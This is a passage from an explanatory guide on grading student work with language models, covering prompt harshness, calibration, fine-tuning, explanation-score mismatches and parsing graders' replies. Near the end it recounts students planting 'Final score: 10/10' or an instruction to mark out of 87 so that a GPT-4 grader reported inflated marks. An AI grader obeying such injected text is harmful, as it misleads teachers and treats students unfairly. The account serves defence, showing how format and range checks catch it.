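GPT-5.5's results show why the table includes bias as well as error. On the machine learning exam, its error was almost the same under the neutral and harsh instructions (3.54 and 3.70). But students received 2.6 fewer marks on average under the harsh instruction, which could easily decide whether someone passes.

### When two errors cancel

On the machine learning exam, the harsh instruction made ten of the 17 open-weights models less accurate and seven more accurate. On the computer vision exam it had improved none of them. These are four of the seven:

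| Model | Machine learning bias, neutral | Bias, harsh | Machine learning MAE, neutral → harsh | Computer vision MAE, neutral → harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +10.44 | −1.55 | 11.12 → 5.58 | 4.50 → 14.91 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.31 | −1.67 | 10.64 → 5.42 | 3.14 → 9.82 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | +14.89 | +2.42 | 16.41 → 9.22 | 5.98 → 12.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +9.13 | +0.09 | 10.36 → 6.79 | 5.20 → 8.77 |

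All seven had been marking too generously, and the harsh instruction lowered their marks. Across the models, the more generous a grader was under the neutral prompt, the more the harsh instruction tended to help it. The correlation between a grader's bias under the neutral prompt and the change in its error was −0.73, excluding Llama-3.1-8B, which gave only zeros.

To see how this affects individual students, suppose a grader never detects that `average` fails on an empty list, so it gives everyone the 3 marks for handling that case. Suppose also that a harsh instruction makes it withhold the 2 marks for clear variable names from everyone, although all the names are clear.

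| Student's program | Deserved mark | Neutral prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on an empty list | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Handles an empty list | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose four students in a class of five forgot to handle the empty list. With the neutral prompt, the model marks those four 3 points too high and the fifth correctly, for an average error of 2.4. With the harsh prompt, it marks the four 1 point too high and the fifth 2 points too low, for an average error of 1.2 and a bias of only +0.4. The teacher would reasonably think the instruction had worked.

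The next class has had a lesson on empty lists, and only one student in five forgets to check for them. The neutral prompt now has an average error of 0.6. The harsh prompt has an error of 1.8 and a bias of −1.4, because four students who deserve 10 get 8. The grader still can't detect the missing check, and the harsh prompt also makes it take off marks that students deserve. In the earlier class, the second mistake happened to offset the first because most students got the question wrong.

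Gemma-3-12B's results resemble those of the first class. Its bias under the harsh instruction was almost zero, but its marks still differed from the human marks by 6.79 on average, more than the two human graders differed from each other. Lenient instructions can mislead in the same way. One such instruction reduced GPT-5.4's error on the computer vision exam from 4.69 to 2.69 by offsetting the model's harshness, but nearly doubled its error on the machine learning exam.

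### Correcting the marks with arithmetic

Calibrating a grader means measuring its error on work that people have marked, working out a correction, and checking the correction on other work. A teacher who just tells the grader to be stricter skips the measurement and can't choose how many marks will come off. Subtracting a set number from every mark lets the teacher choose, and several studies of essay grading have measured how well this works.

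Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. Their root mean squared error averaged 191 points. Estimating each model's average bias from ten human-scored essays and subtracting it reduced the error on other essays to 167 points. Using 30 essays instead reduced it only to 162, and using 100 only to 160. A large error remained because the models' scores also ranked the essays differently from the human scores.

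This matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest models, failed many essays that human graders had passed, and these made up 56% of all the essays. After a correction based on 100 essays, this share fell to 10%, but another 16% were essays that the model now passed and human graders had failed.

Adding a constant to the marks also can't fix a grader that squeezes them together, and a warning in the prompt doesn't seem to either. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues) tested 27 prompts on each of three models, using 153 psychology essays from three British universities. Some of the prompts warned the model that language models tend to squeeze marks towards the middle. The best prompt differed between models and between universities, and the worst prompts produced marks that were less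 accurate than giving every essay the class average. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same universities, used each model's best overall prompt on 608 other assignments. GPT-5.4's prompt included the warning, but the model still over-marked the weakest work and under-marked the strongest, as the other two models did.

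They also tried stretching the models' marks until they were as spread out as the human ones. This raised the average error, since stretching enlarges a model's random mistakes along with the real differences between students. More flexible corrections need more marked work than most courses have. In a study of general model judges, *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) found that a curved correction beat a straight-line one with 1,500 human-scored examples, but matched the human scores less well than the straight-line one with 100.

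For most teachers, then, the practical choice is to subtract a constant from the model's marks. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that bias differs between the qualities being marked, so it makes sense to work out a separate constant for each question or criterion. Each constant applies only to one exam and one version of the model. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by an average of 133 points out of 1,000.

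### Trying to rescue a harsh prompt

Instructors often write their own prompts, and some will include an instruction like the ban on partial credit. Habibullah and colleagues therefore looked for ways to keep the harsh instruction without damaging the grading. They tested two methods on the first 100 students of the computer vision exam, using four models whose grading had failed under that instruction.

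One was to make a separate call for each line of the rubric, 40 calls per student instead of three, in the hope that a model would find it harder to refuse all credit for a small, concrete task. The other used three calls per question. The model marked the question once with the harsh prompt and once with the neutral one, then acted as an arbiter, with neutral instructions to settle any differences by the rubric's scale for partial credit. These are the errors out of 35:

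| Model | Neutral | Harsh | Harsh, one call per criterion | Harsh and neutral, with arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 2.24 | 8.90 | 5.01 | 2.64 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.59 | 27.25 | 26.27 | 3.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.77 | 27.26 | 27.26 | 7.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8.02 | 21.24 | 20.00 | 9.29 |

Grading each rubric line in a separate call reduced the error only for GLM-4-32B, and its error was still more than twice its level under neutral instructions. Llama-3.1-8B gave no marks for any line of the rubric, just as it had given none for any question. Splitting up the work doesn't remove the cause, because a ban on partial credit applies to a two-mark step as much as to a twelve-mark question.

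The arbiter brought all four models back to roughly their neutral level, mostly by agreeing with the neutral mark. The teacher therefore pays for three calls to get about what one neutral call would have given, so deleting the harsh sentences is cheaper.

Letting the model reason at length before it answers helps somewhat. With this setting on, Gemini Flash-Lite's error under the harsh instruction fell from 5.75 to 3.73 marks on the full class. Its error under the neutral instruction with the same setting was 2.05, so the harsh wording still added about 1.7 marks to the error.

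### Training the grader on human marks

The most effective fix was to train the models on marks that people had already given. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open-weights models, which means they continued the models' training on examples of one particular task. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Each example was one student's answer to one question, and the target was the average of the two human marks. The two exams together supplied about 3,900 examples. The researchers kept a fifth of the students out of the training for testing.

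These are the errors for the 114 test students on the computer vision exam, where the human graders differed by 2.83:

| Model | Before, neutral | Before, harsh | After, neutral | After, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.60 | 12.00 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.06 | 23.81 | 1.89 | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.76 | 17.28 | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.29 | 10.10 | 1.88 | 1.93 |
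| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.99 | 25.28 | 2.01 | 1.96 |

On the machine learning exam, the errors had ranged from 4.66 to 12.30 before training and ranged from 3.29 to 3.53 after it. Training also spread out Llama-3.1-8B's marks, which had been bunched too closely together. Their standard deviation on the computer vision exam rose from 2.1 to more than 7, close to the human graders' 8.0. Every model still marked too generously on both exams, but by less than one mark on average.

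After training, the harsh, rigorous and exacting instructions raised the error by at most 0.32 marks on either exam. The lenient instruction had little effect on four of the models, but it raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's error on the machine learning exam from 3.45 to 5.26, slightly above the human disagreement level.

A grader that hardly responds to "be harsh" may also hardly respond when a department rewrites the prompt to match a new marking policy, though the researchers didn't test that. The model will probably also learn to overlook any fault that the human graders routinely missed.

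A department may not need 3,900 examples. Training on the computer vision exam alone, with about 1,500 answers from 456 students, gave an average error of 1.90 on that exam, compared with 1.87 for the combined set. Training only on the machine learning exam helped less, reducing the average error on the computer vision exam from 5.54 to 3.57, which is still above the human level. Both exams came from the same university and had similar marking schemes, so marks from another institution might help even less.

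Much smaller sets may not be enough for open-weights models. In *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) trained models to grade short written answers and found that small amounts of data did little for Meta's open Llama models. Fine-tuning worked better with OpenAI's paid service, which OpenAI advertises as giving results from as few as 100 examples. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly once the researchers added many cheap, machine-written training examples.

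## Checking the judgement on each criterion and the explanation

A grader can give the right total and still misjudge most of the program. The student then gets misleading comments, and the teacher can't tell which line of the rubric needs attention.

### Errors that cancel in the total

The `average` program from the first section crashes on an empty list and deserves 7 out of 10. Suppose a model marks it like this:

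| Criterion | Right mark | Model's mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mean for a list with numbers in it | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Returns 0 for an empty list | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Clear variable names | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **7** | **0** |

The total is correct, but the marks for all three criteria are wrong. The errors add up to 6 marks if their signs are ignored, but they cancel out in the total. The student is also wrongly told that the working loop has a fault and that the crash does not exist.

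Habibullah and colleagues measured this kind of cancelling across whole classes. For each question *q*, they took the model's average bias, *b*, and calculated

hidden error = Σ|*b*<sub>q</sub>| − |Σ*b*<sub>q</sub>|

The hidden error is zero if the model errs in the same direction on every question. With the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had biases of +0.89, −1.30 and −0.75 on the three questions of the computer vision exam. Their sizes add up to 2.94 marks, but the bias in the total was −1.16, so 1.78 marks of error, or 61%, cancelled out in the total. This was the most cancellation in any of the 44 runs. The 17 open-weights models had no hidden error under the harsh instruction, which pushed marks down on every question. A teacher therefore has most reason to check individual questions when the overall bias is close to zero and the grader looks safest.

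Checking each question separately also helps when the errors don't cancel out. Gemini Flash-Lite over-marked the machine learning exam by 5.98 marks, 4.00 of them on the first question, which covered regression (predicting a number from data). That question carried 26 of the 65 marks but accounted for two thirds of the excess, so its rubric is the first thing to check.

On the Linux exam from the second section, GPT-5.2's average grade almost matched the instructors' because its errors on individual answers cancelled out. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues gave it the instructors' rubric, and its average was 5.40 out of 10, against the instructors' 5.41. But the instructors gave full marks to about 557 of the 1,200 answers and zero to about 350, while GPT-5.2 gave full marks to 381 and zero to 213. It gave part marks far more often than the instructors did, grading good answers too low and bad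 ones too high.

### Agreement on single questions

Correlations also look better for totals than for single questions. Habibullah and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order in which the model and the human graders rank the students. They could calculate it for every question in 37 runs on each exam. In all 74, the correlation for the total was higher than for the weakest question. The median gap was 0.20 on the computer vision exam and 0.12 on the machine learning exam. These are some of the results for computer vision:

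| Model and prompt | Adapting a ready-made classifier | Building a classifier | Labelling image regions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, neutral | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, neutral, with extra reasoning | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, neutral | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, harsh | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Part of the gap comes from adding up the marks. Suppose the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.65 on each of three equally weighted questions, each student does equally well on all three, and the model's errors are independent. When the marks are added, the real differences between students triple, but the random errors grow only by a factor of √3. The correlation for the total is then 0.83, although no single judgement has improved. A high correlation for totals may be good enough for ranking a class,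 but it is weak evidence that the comments on each question are right.

On each exam, one question had the lowest correlation with the human marks in most of the 37 runs: building a classifier on the computer vision exam (30 runs) and the regression question on the machine learning exam (27 runs). Inconsistent human marks could cause this, but they can't be the main reason on the computer vision exam. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 0.90 on that exam's classifier question against the same human marks, so something in the question was hard for weaker models to judge.

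Training can also change which question models grade least accurately. After Habibullah and colleagues trained five small models on human marks, the largest errors were on labelling image regions, the most open-ended question. The models were off by 1.1 to 1.3 marks on that question and by 0.6 to 1.0 on the other two.

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues sorted their 16 exercises into four levels. Level 1 commands only display information, level 2 commands create or move files, level 3 covers permissions, searches and chains of commands, and level 4 covers tasks such as managing running processes. The researchers measured agreement with a form of intraclass correlation that ignores a constant difference in harshness and equals 1 when agreement is otherwise complete. These are the results with the rubric in the prompt:

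| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.894 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| GLM 5 | 0.858 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.820 |

The table gives little support for the researchers' conclusion that agreement falls as questions get harder, or for their advice to keep levels 3 and 4 for human review. Three of the four models agreed with the instructors slightly better at level 4 than at level 3, and Claude and GLM did worst at level 2. With only 16 exercises, one awkward question could also shift the result for a whole level. The rubric made a clearer difference than difficulty did. Without it, agreement at level 2 was between 0.712 and 0.773.

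Marks for single answers were still much less reliable than these figures suggest. The exercises were worth between 0.25 and 1.25 marks each. With the rubric, the models' average error was between 0.10 and 0.13 marks, while the instructors differed from one another by an average of 0.028.

In this evidence, the kind of question that gave models the most trouble varied. Weaker models struggled most where students had to build something themselves, and trained models struggled most with the most open-ended task. Older evidence from the first section points to edge cases.

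### Measuring agreement on one line of the rubric

Both studies compare marks for whole questions. On the computer vision exam, one question covered 11 to 16 rubric lines, so errors can cancel out within a question, as they do in a total. To find these errors, the teacher needs human marks for each criterion, as the second section recommends.

The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading here. Suppose 90 of 100 students handle the empty list correctly. A grader that gives everyone the 3 marks agrees with the human graders on 90 programs, but it hasn't detected a single failure. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

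κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching verdicts, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. In this example both are 0.9, so kappa is 0.

A teacher can learn more about what to fix from two simpler figures: the share of failing programs that received the criterion's marks anyway, which measures rubric leniency, and the share of passing programs that were refused them. For this grader, the figures are 100% and 0%. A criterion that almost everyone meets needs extra failing examples, because ten failures are too few for a precise estimate.

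### Sorting the wrong judgements

The teacher should read the disagreements as well as count them, because different mistakes need different remedies.

A model can give marks for work that is missing from the answer. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four models marked 224 real answers from Chinese high-school mathematics exams. One student had to find the sides of a triangle, and wrote that all three were equal by the law of cosines, without showing the algebra. The expert gave 9 marks out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro identified the missing algebra but still gave 14, on the grounds that mentioning the law "implies this step was performed". The same mistake in a programming assignment would be to give marks for a comment such as `# handle the empty list` with no code beneath it.

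Habibullah and colleagues describe a student who received 12 out of 12 from both human graders on the first computer vision question. Feedback from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B included the criticism that the student had not properly frozen the backbone, the ready-made part of the network that training should leave unchanged. Either this criticism was false or both graders missed the fault, and only checking the notebook could show which. The feedback also listed an unattempted bonus task as a fault. The student had not attempted it, but bonus tasks carried separate marks, so this was no reason to deduct any of the 12.

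The model can **miss a fault**, as it did with the crash in `average`. These mistakes are the hardest to find by reading explanations, because the explanation doesn't mention the missed fault. People miss faults too. In *Applying Large Language Models to Enhance the Assessment of Java Programming Assignments*, Grandel, Schmidt and Leach (2025) planned to use the human grades from three university courses as the correct answers, but found that the graders had overlooked some of the students' mistakes.

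**Models sometimes penalise valid alternatives.** The model described in the rubric section criticised students for using different variable names from the reference solution. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues found the same problem with file names. Some students chose a different file or folder name from the reference solution in an early exercise and correctly used it again later, but the model penalised the later answer for not matching the reference. The researchers noticed this while reading answers and don't say how often it happened. Mao and colleagues had a category for valid methods that the model failed to recognise, but none of the 64 large disagreements they examined belonged in it. The risk may be greater in computing, where reference solutions contain many arbitrary names.

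Sometimes code that works the same way as the required answer should still lose the mark. One criterion in Grandel and colleagues' work required the short Java form `map(this::aMethod)`, so the longer `map(item -> aMethod(item))` fails even though it does the same thing. Their prompt allowed alternatives that work the same way unless the style was poor, so a model might reasonably accept the longer form. Grandel and colleagues therefore put both a correct and an incorrect example in every criterion.

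**The model can penalise one fault several times.** On the Linux exam, an unexpected file name could cost the student marks in every later exercise that used the file. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues think that showing the model the whole exam would help but not fully solve the problem. Grading linked questions in one call, as Hajizada and colleagues did with notebooks, applies the same remedy on a smaller scale.

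### Marks of zero beside explanations that give credit

An explanation can support a wrong judgement, but in an explanation-score mismatch it conflicts with the score. In the simplest case, the marks listed in the explanation don't add up to the recorded score. For example, the explanation lists 5, 0 and 2 marks, but the recorded score is 8. Software can catch this without analysing the student's program.

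The best evidence concerns an extreme version, in which the explanation lists marks but the score is zero. With the harsh instruction from the previous section, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 of the 570 students zero on the first computer vision question, and Qwen3-Coder-30B gave 357 of them zero. Habibullah and colleagues checked the explanations by hand:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
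| Scores of zero | 437 | 357 |
| Explanation lists marks earned | 86 (20%) | 152 (43%) |
| Average marks listed in those cases (out of 12) | 2.60 | 2.75 |
| Most marks listed | 10.0 | 8.5 |

In the case with 10 marks, both human graders gave the student 12 out of 12. According to the model's explanation, the student had completed most tasks correctly. The marks it listed for separate tasks, such as 1.5 for preparing the images and 0.5 for loading the data, added up to 10, but the recorded score was 0.

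These contradictions are useful warnings, but they reveal only a minority of the bad marks. With the same harsh instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave only 8 students zero on this question, so nearly all of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's 437 zeros were probably undeserved. For 351 of those zeros, the explanation listed no marks, so a check for contradictions would have found nothing wrong.

Replacing each contradicted zero with the sum of the listed marks would also have corrected very little of the error. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it would have added 86 × 2.60 marks, or about 0.4 per student across the class, against an average error of 20.29 out of 35. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, it would have added about 0.7 per student, against an average error of 14.91.

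The hand check covered only zeros, given by two models with a prompt that had already broken their grading. It doesn't show how often a model gives a score of 6 when its marks add up to 8, or how common these problems are with a neutral prompt.

### Errors that the model mentions but barely penalises

A mismatch can also make the mark too high, when the model describes a serious error but still gives nearly full marks. Detailed cases come from the mathematics exams.

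One student had to simplify a trigonometric function and wrote 2 sin 2*x* instead of 2 sin *x* cos *x*, which equals sin 2*x*. Gemini 3 Pro's explanation labelled this a "Major Error", but the model still gave credit for most of the later work, which used the wrong function. It awarded 11 marks out of 14, while the expert had given 2. Another student checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving a general rule, and also left a term out of a sum. The explanation listed both faults, but the model took off only 4 marks, for a score of 10, while the expert had given 5.

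In both cases the explanation is consistent with the score. In the second, the model listed 6 out of 7 for one part and 4 out of 7 for the other, which adds up to the 10 it gave. The mistake was in how many marks it took off for each error. Mao and colleagues also conclude that the model had found the errors in these cases, and that its main problem was applying the marking policy.

In the trigonometry case, the expert's rubric gave no marks for the later parts after an early mistake, while the model gave credit for work that followed correctly from the wrong function. Neither policy is wrong in itself, and the people who marked the cricket program in the first section followed the more generous one. A rubric should therefore specify how an early error affects later marks, so that the decision isn't left to the model.

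Mao and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate over-marking, so they don't show how common it is. Their overall results do show that large disagreements were frequent. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the expert by at least 2 marks on 28.7% of the answers, and the best of the four models, Qwen 3.5 Plus, did so on 26.3%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, none differed by that much. The researchers sorted Gemini's 64 large disagreements by cause:

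| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| How heavily to penalise a mistake | 26 |
| Gaps in the logic that the expert penalised and the model tolerated | 20 |
| Skipped steps or unusual presentation | 18 |

How far this applies to programming is uncertain. A proof with a missing step loses marks because the student has to show the reasoning, whereas a short program that works is usually complete. But under any rubric that gives marks for partly correct code, the grader also has to decide how serious each error is.

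### Why a model might contradict itself

Habibullah and colleagues considered whether conflicting instructions could explain why a model gives a zero beside a list of earned marks. The model might follow the harsh prompt's ban on partial credit when it fills in the score, but follow the rubric's list of marks when it writes the explanation.

The test described in the previous section counts against this idea. Removing the list of marks should have eased the conflict and improved the harsh prompt's results, but they got worse or hardly changed. The shorter prompt alone doesn't explain the worse results on the computer vision exam, because removing the list from the neutral prompt raised the error by at most 0.85 marks.

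The researchers suggest that the listed marks may instead help keep the score above zero by giving the model small amounts to add up. The experiment can't settle the question because it left the rest of the rubric in the prompt, so it only weakened the conflict.

Neither idea explains all the kinds of failure described in the previous section. Of 19 models given the harsh instruction, only five gave many zeros on the first question but gave most of those students marks on the second, as expected under the conflict account. Another five gave almost all zeros, and the other nine mostly just gave lower marks. The same model could also fail differently on different exams. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave marks on the second question to 65% of the students who got zero from it on the first in the computer vision exam, but to only 13% in the machine learning exam. The cause is still unknown, so a teacher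 can't assume that rewording one sentence will remove the contradictions.

### Does it help to write the explanation first?

As the first section explained, a model that writes the mark first may settle on it before working through any reasons. Asking for the explanation first requires nothing extra and is a sensible default, but it doesn't fully solve the problem.

The models in the mathematics study had to analyse the student's steps before giving a score, and they still made the errors described above. When Mao and colleagues added a separate verification stage before the score, Gemini 3 Pro's share of large disagreements rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Even when given two marked answers to the same problem, the two most accurate models, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's exact mark on fewer than 40% of answers.

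Results from the programming exams are more encouraging for weaker models. Habibullah and colleagues switched on a setting that lets Gemini Flash-Lite reason at length before replying. On the computer vision exam, this helped most on the question the model had judged worst, raising the correlation from 0.65 to 0.88. On the machine learning exam, the average error fell from 7.53 to 5.37 marks, but the bias went from 5.98 marks too generous to 4.04 too harsh. The already accurate Gemini 3 Flash Preview gained almost nothing. On the first 100 students, its error rose from 1.23 to 1.39 marks on one exam and fell from 3.87 to 3.76 on the other.

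Whether the grade or the justification comes first in the visible reply may matter less for models that reason before replying. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues asked for the grade before the justification, but used each model's default settings, which can include such reasoning. None of these three studies compared the two orders with everything else the same, so a teacher who wants to know how much the order matters has to have the model mark the same sample both ways.

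### What a consistent explanation can show

Even when an explanation agrees with the mark, the model may not have reached the mark that way. The 351 undisputed zeros show that such agreement can mean little. So does the triangle answer, which Gemini 3 Pro called completely correct and gave full marks, 5 more than the expert gave.

A teacher can test an explanation by changing the program. Suppose a grader gives `average` 7 out of 10 and says that it took off 3 marks for the crash on an empty list. The teacher adds two lines at the start of the function:

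```python
    if not marks:
        return 0
```

The new program deserves 10. If the crash was the real reason for the deduction, the mark should rise by 3, and the marks for the other two criteria should stay the same. If the total stays at 7 and the grader gives a new complaint, the first explanation was a poor guide to how the grader behaves. Some graders vary from one run to the next, so the teacher should have each version marked several times before concluding anything.

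The teacher can also make the opposite change by removing the check for an empty list from a correct program, then see whether the model takes off the 3 marks and gives the right reason. A few such pairs for each important criterion test whether the model responds to the code itself, which the teacher can't tell from reading its explanations.

### Asking for the code behind each verdict

Grandel and colleagues built GreAIter, a grading tool in which the model first copies out the relevant method from the student's program as evidence for each criterion, then labels the criterion "correct" or "incorrect". Finally, it writes a summary of the mistakes with suggested feedback. The researchers say this order helps stop the model from skipping criteria, inventing things or judging the wrong part of the code. A human grader then looks at the code beside each reported mistake to confirm that it is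 real.

Checking the reported mistakes is much quicker for a human grader than searching the whole program. But checking only those mistakes protects students from invented faults without finding the ones the model missed. To find rubric leniency, someone also has to check some of the "correct" verdicts.

Short quotations are easier to check than whole methods. A teacher can ask the model to return four things for each criterion, in this order: the lines of code that matter most, a one-sentence reason, the mark, and the maximum mark. If the required code is missing, the model should leave the quotation empty and say what it looked for. Software can then confirm that every quotation really comes from the program, and add up the marks:

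```python
def check(program, verdicts, stated_total):
    flags = []
    for v in verdicts:
        quote = v["quote"].strip()
        if v["mark"] > 0 and not quote:
            flags.append(v["criterion"] + ": marks given, but no code quoted")
        elif quote not in program:
            flags.append(v["criterion"] + ": quoted code is not in the program")
    total = sum(v["mark"] for v in verdicts)
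    if total != stated_total:
        flags.append(f"marks add up to {total}, but the model gave {stated_total}")
    return total, flags
```

A version for real use should ignore differences in spacing, since the model may change the indentation when it copies a line. It should also check that each criterion appears exactly once, because a skipped criterion would otherwise count as zero.

The function returns its own sum, not the model's total. Asking the model for a total is still useful, because a difference between the two is a warning sign. The model may have changed its judgement on a criterion or deducted marks for something outside the rubric, so the teacher should read the reply before accepting either number. For the student who got 12 out of 12 from the human graders, the model's total was 0 and the sum was 10, which was much closer but still too low.

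Adding the marks outside the model corrects only the arithmetic. In the previous section's experiment, each model graded one criterion per call and software added the marks. The share of the 100 students with a total of zero fell from 18% to 3% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 99% to 56% for Mistral-Small-24B, but both models' average errors hardly improved.

### Finding the errors that pass these checks

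The function above can't catch a genuine quotation that doesn't support the judgement. In the original `average` example, if the model quotes `total = 0` as evidence that an empty list gives 0, the quotation is genuine and the marks add up, so the function flags nothing. But a person who sees that line beside "returns 0 for an empty list" has a good chance of noticing that the line doesn't return anything.

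Each kind of mistake therefore needs its own check:

| Possible mistake | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| Credit for absent code | The quotation is empty, contains only a comment, or is not in the program |
| Invented fault | Run the program on an input that the model says will fail |
| Missed fault | Compare each mark with the test for that criterion, and read a sample of the full marks |
| Valid alternative refused | The program passes the test, but the model refuses the mark |
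| One fault counted twice | The same quoted line appears beside two deductions |
| Listed marks and total disagree | Add the marks outside the model |
| Serious error, small deduction | Compare the reason with the marks the rubric sets for that error |

Some of these flags will be false alarms. For instance, one line can break two separate criteria, and a program can pass a weak test and still have the fault the model describes.

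The last check in the table is hard to automate because software has to interpret the written reason. One option is to give a second model the criterion and the reason, without the mark, and have it estimate what mark the reason supports. If it gives 2 out of 5 and the recorded mark is 5, someone should look at the program. The second model can be wrong too, so its estimate should not replace the recorded mark. It also can't detect a false reason, because it isn't given the code.

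Simpler criteria make it easier to check whether a mark matches its explanation. If the rubric gives either 3 marks or 0 for handling an empty list, a comment that the program crashes on one is consistent only with 0. If the model can give any mark from 0 to 3, the teacher has to decide whether a 2 with the same comment is a contradiction or a lenient judgement.

The teacher should try these checks on real student work before relying on them. In the mathematics study, the same models also marked 224 solutions that other models had written in the style of students. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the experts by at least 2 marks on 12.8% of these, less than half its rate on the real answers. The researchers also rewrote 72 real answers that Gemini had badly misjudged, to tidy the presentation without changing the reasoning. Gemini still misjudged 64 of them by at least 2 marks, so untidy writing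 was not the main difficulty. If the same is true of programming assignments, a grader that passes every check on machine-written submissions could make twice as many serious errors on a real class's work as on those submissions.

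## Turning the reply into a recorded grade

The model's reply is text, but a gradebook stores numbers, so software has to find the mark in the reply, check that the rubric allows it, handle replies with no usable mark, and round the total if necessary. A mistake at any of these steps can change a student's grade even if the model judged the program correctly.

### A course where many replies were unreadable

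*Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an introductory course on generative AI that 1,028 students took at National Taiwan University in spring 2024. GPT-4 Turbo marked six of the assignments, mostly written work. Its prompt was to analyse the work and then give the mark in the form "Final score:" followed by a number. Students ran the grader themselves and handed in a reply they were satisfied with. The staff's software then searched that reply with a regular expression, a pattern that matches text in a particular format.

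If the model wrote "I would give this 8 out of 10" instead, the pattern did not match. Of the 838 students whose survey answers the researchers analysed, 51.3% had received replies in the wrong format and had to generate new ones until the format was right. The share of replies with the wrong format may have been much smaller, because a student could request about 80 evaluations for a two-week assignment. If a student made 60 requests during the course and 1.2% of replies had the wrong format, the student would have about a 52% chance of receiving at least one.

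The pattern could also pick up the wrong number. One student submitted only a request to say "Final score: 10/10". The model sometimes repeated this line while assessing the work, and the software took the 10 as the mark. Over 20 runs, this submission averaged 8.5. Another student added instructions to mark the essay out of 87 and got 94 in all 20 runs, on an assignment with a maximum of 10. Checking that each mark was within the allowed range would have caught the 94 but not the 10.

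### Asking for a fixed format and checking it

Graders now usually ask for JSON. For the `average` program that crashes on an empty list, the marks in the reply could look like this:

```json
{"marks": {"mean": 5, "empty_list": 0, "names": 2}}
```

A full reply would also include the quotations and reasons described in the previous section. The software should check that the JSON is readable, that every criterion is there, and that the rubric allows each mark:

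```python
import json

ALLOWED = {
    "mean": [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5],
    "empty_list": [0, 3],
    "names": [0, 1, 2],
}

def read_reply(text):
    try:
        marks = json.loads(text)["marks"]
    except (ValueError, KeyError, TypeError):
        return None, "unreadable"
    if not isinstance(marks, dict) or set(marks) != set(ALLOWED):
        return None, "missing or extra criterion"
    for name, mark in marks.items():
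        if mark not in ALLOWED[name]:
            return None, f"{name}: {mark} is not an allowed mark"
    return sum(marks.values()), "ok"
```

If any check fails, the function returns `None`, which in Python means "no value". It would reject a mark of 94 or 2.4.

The check for missing criteria matters most when the software tries to repair damaged JSON. For the open-weights models, Habibullah and colleagues first tried a strict reader, then a more tolerant one, then a repair tool. If a reply stops after the second criterion, a repair tool may close the brackets and produce valid JSON with no mark for variable names. If the software then added up the marks without checking for missing criteria, the student would lose two marks because the model's reply was incomplete.

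Strong models now rarely produce badly formatted replies. Habibullah and colleagues ran OpenAI and Anthropic models on a whole class 15 times, and their software could read every one of the tens of thousands of replies.

Some systems can also enforce the format by blocking, as the model writes, any fragment of text that would break the required structure. When Habibullah and colleagues tried this on their open-weights set-up, it changed no score and made marking 6.9 times slower.

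Requiring a format doesn't guarantee a complete reply. The researchers' requests to the Gemini models specified the JSON structure, but some marks were still missing after all retries. The surviving failure logs record 709 missing marks for individual questions. In 705 of these cases the reply was cut off at the length limit, and in the other four the JSON was unreadable.

The limit was about 65,000 tokens (the fragments of text in which a model writes), while a mark with a short explanation needs a few hundred. In one run on the computer vision exam, failed calls took between 149 and 316 seconds, while normal calls took five or six. The model had probably kept writing without finishing its answer. A lower limit would stop such replies sooner, but it would need to leave room for any reasoning the model does before it answers.

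### When to ask again

If the server is busy or the connection drops, the software can wait a few seconds and send the same request again. Resending may not help when the reply is cut off or badly formatted, depending on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each fragment. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most likely fragment, so the same prompt tends to fail in the same way.

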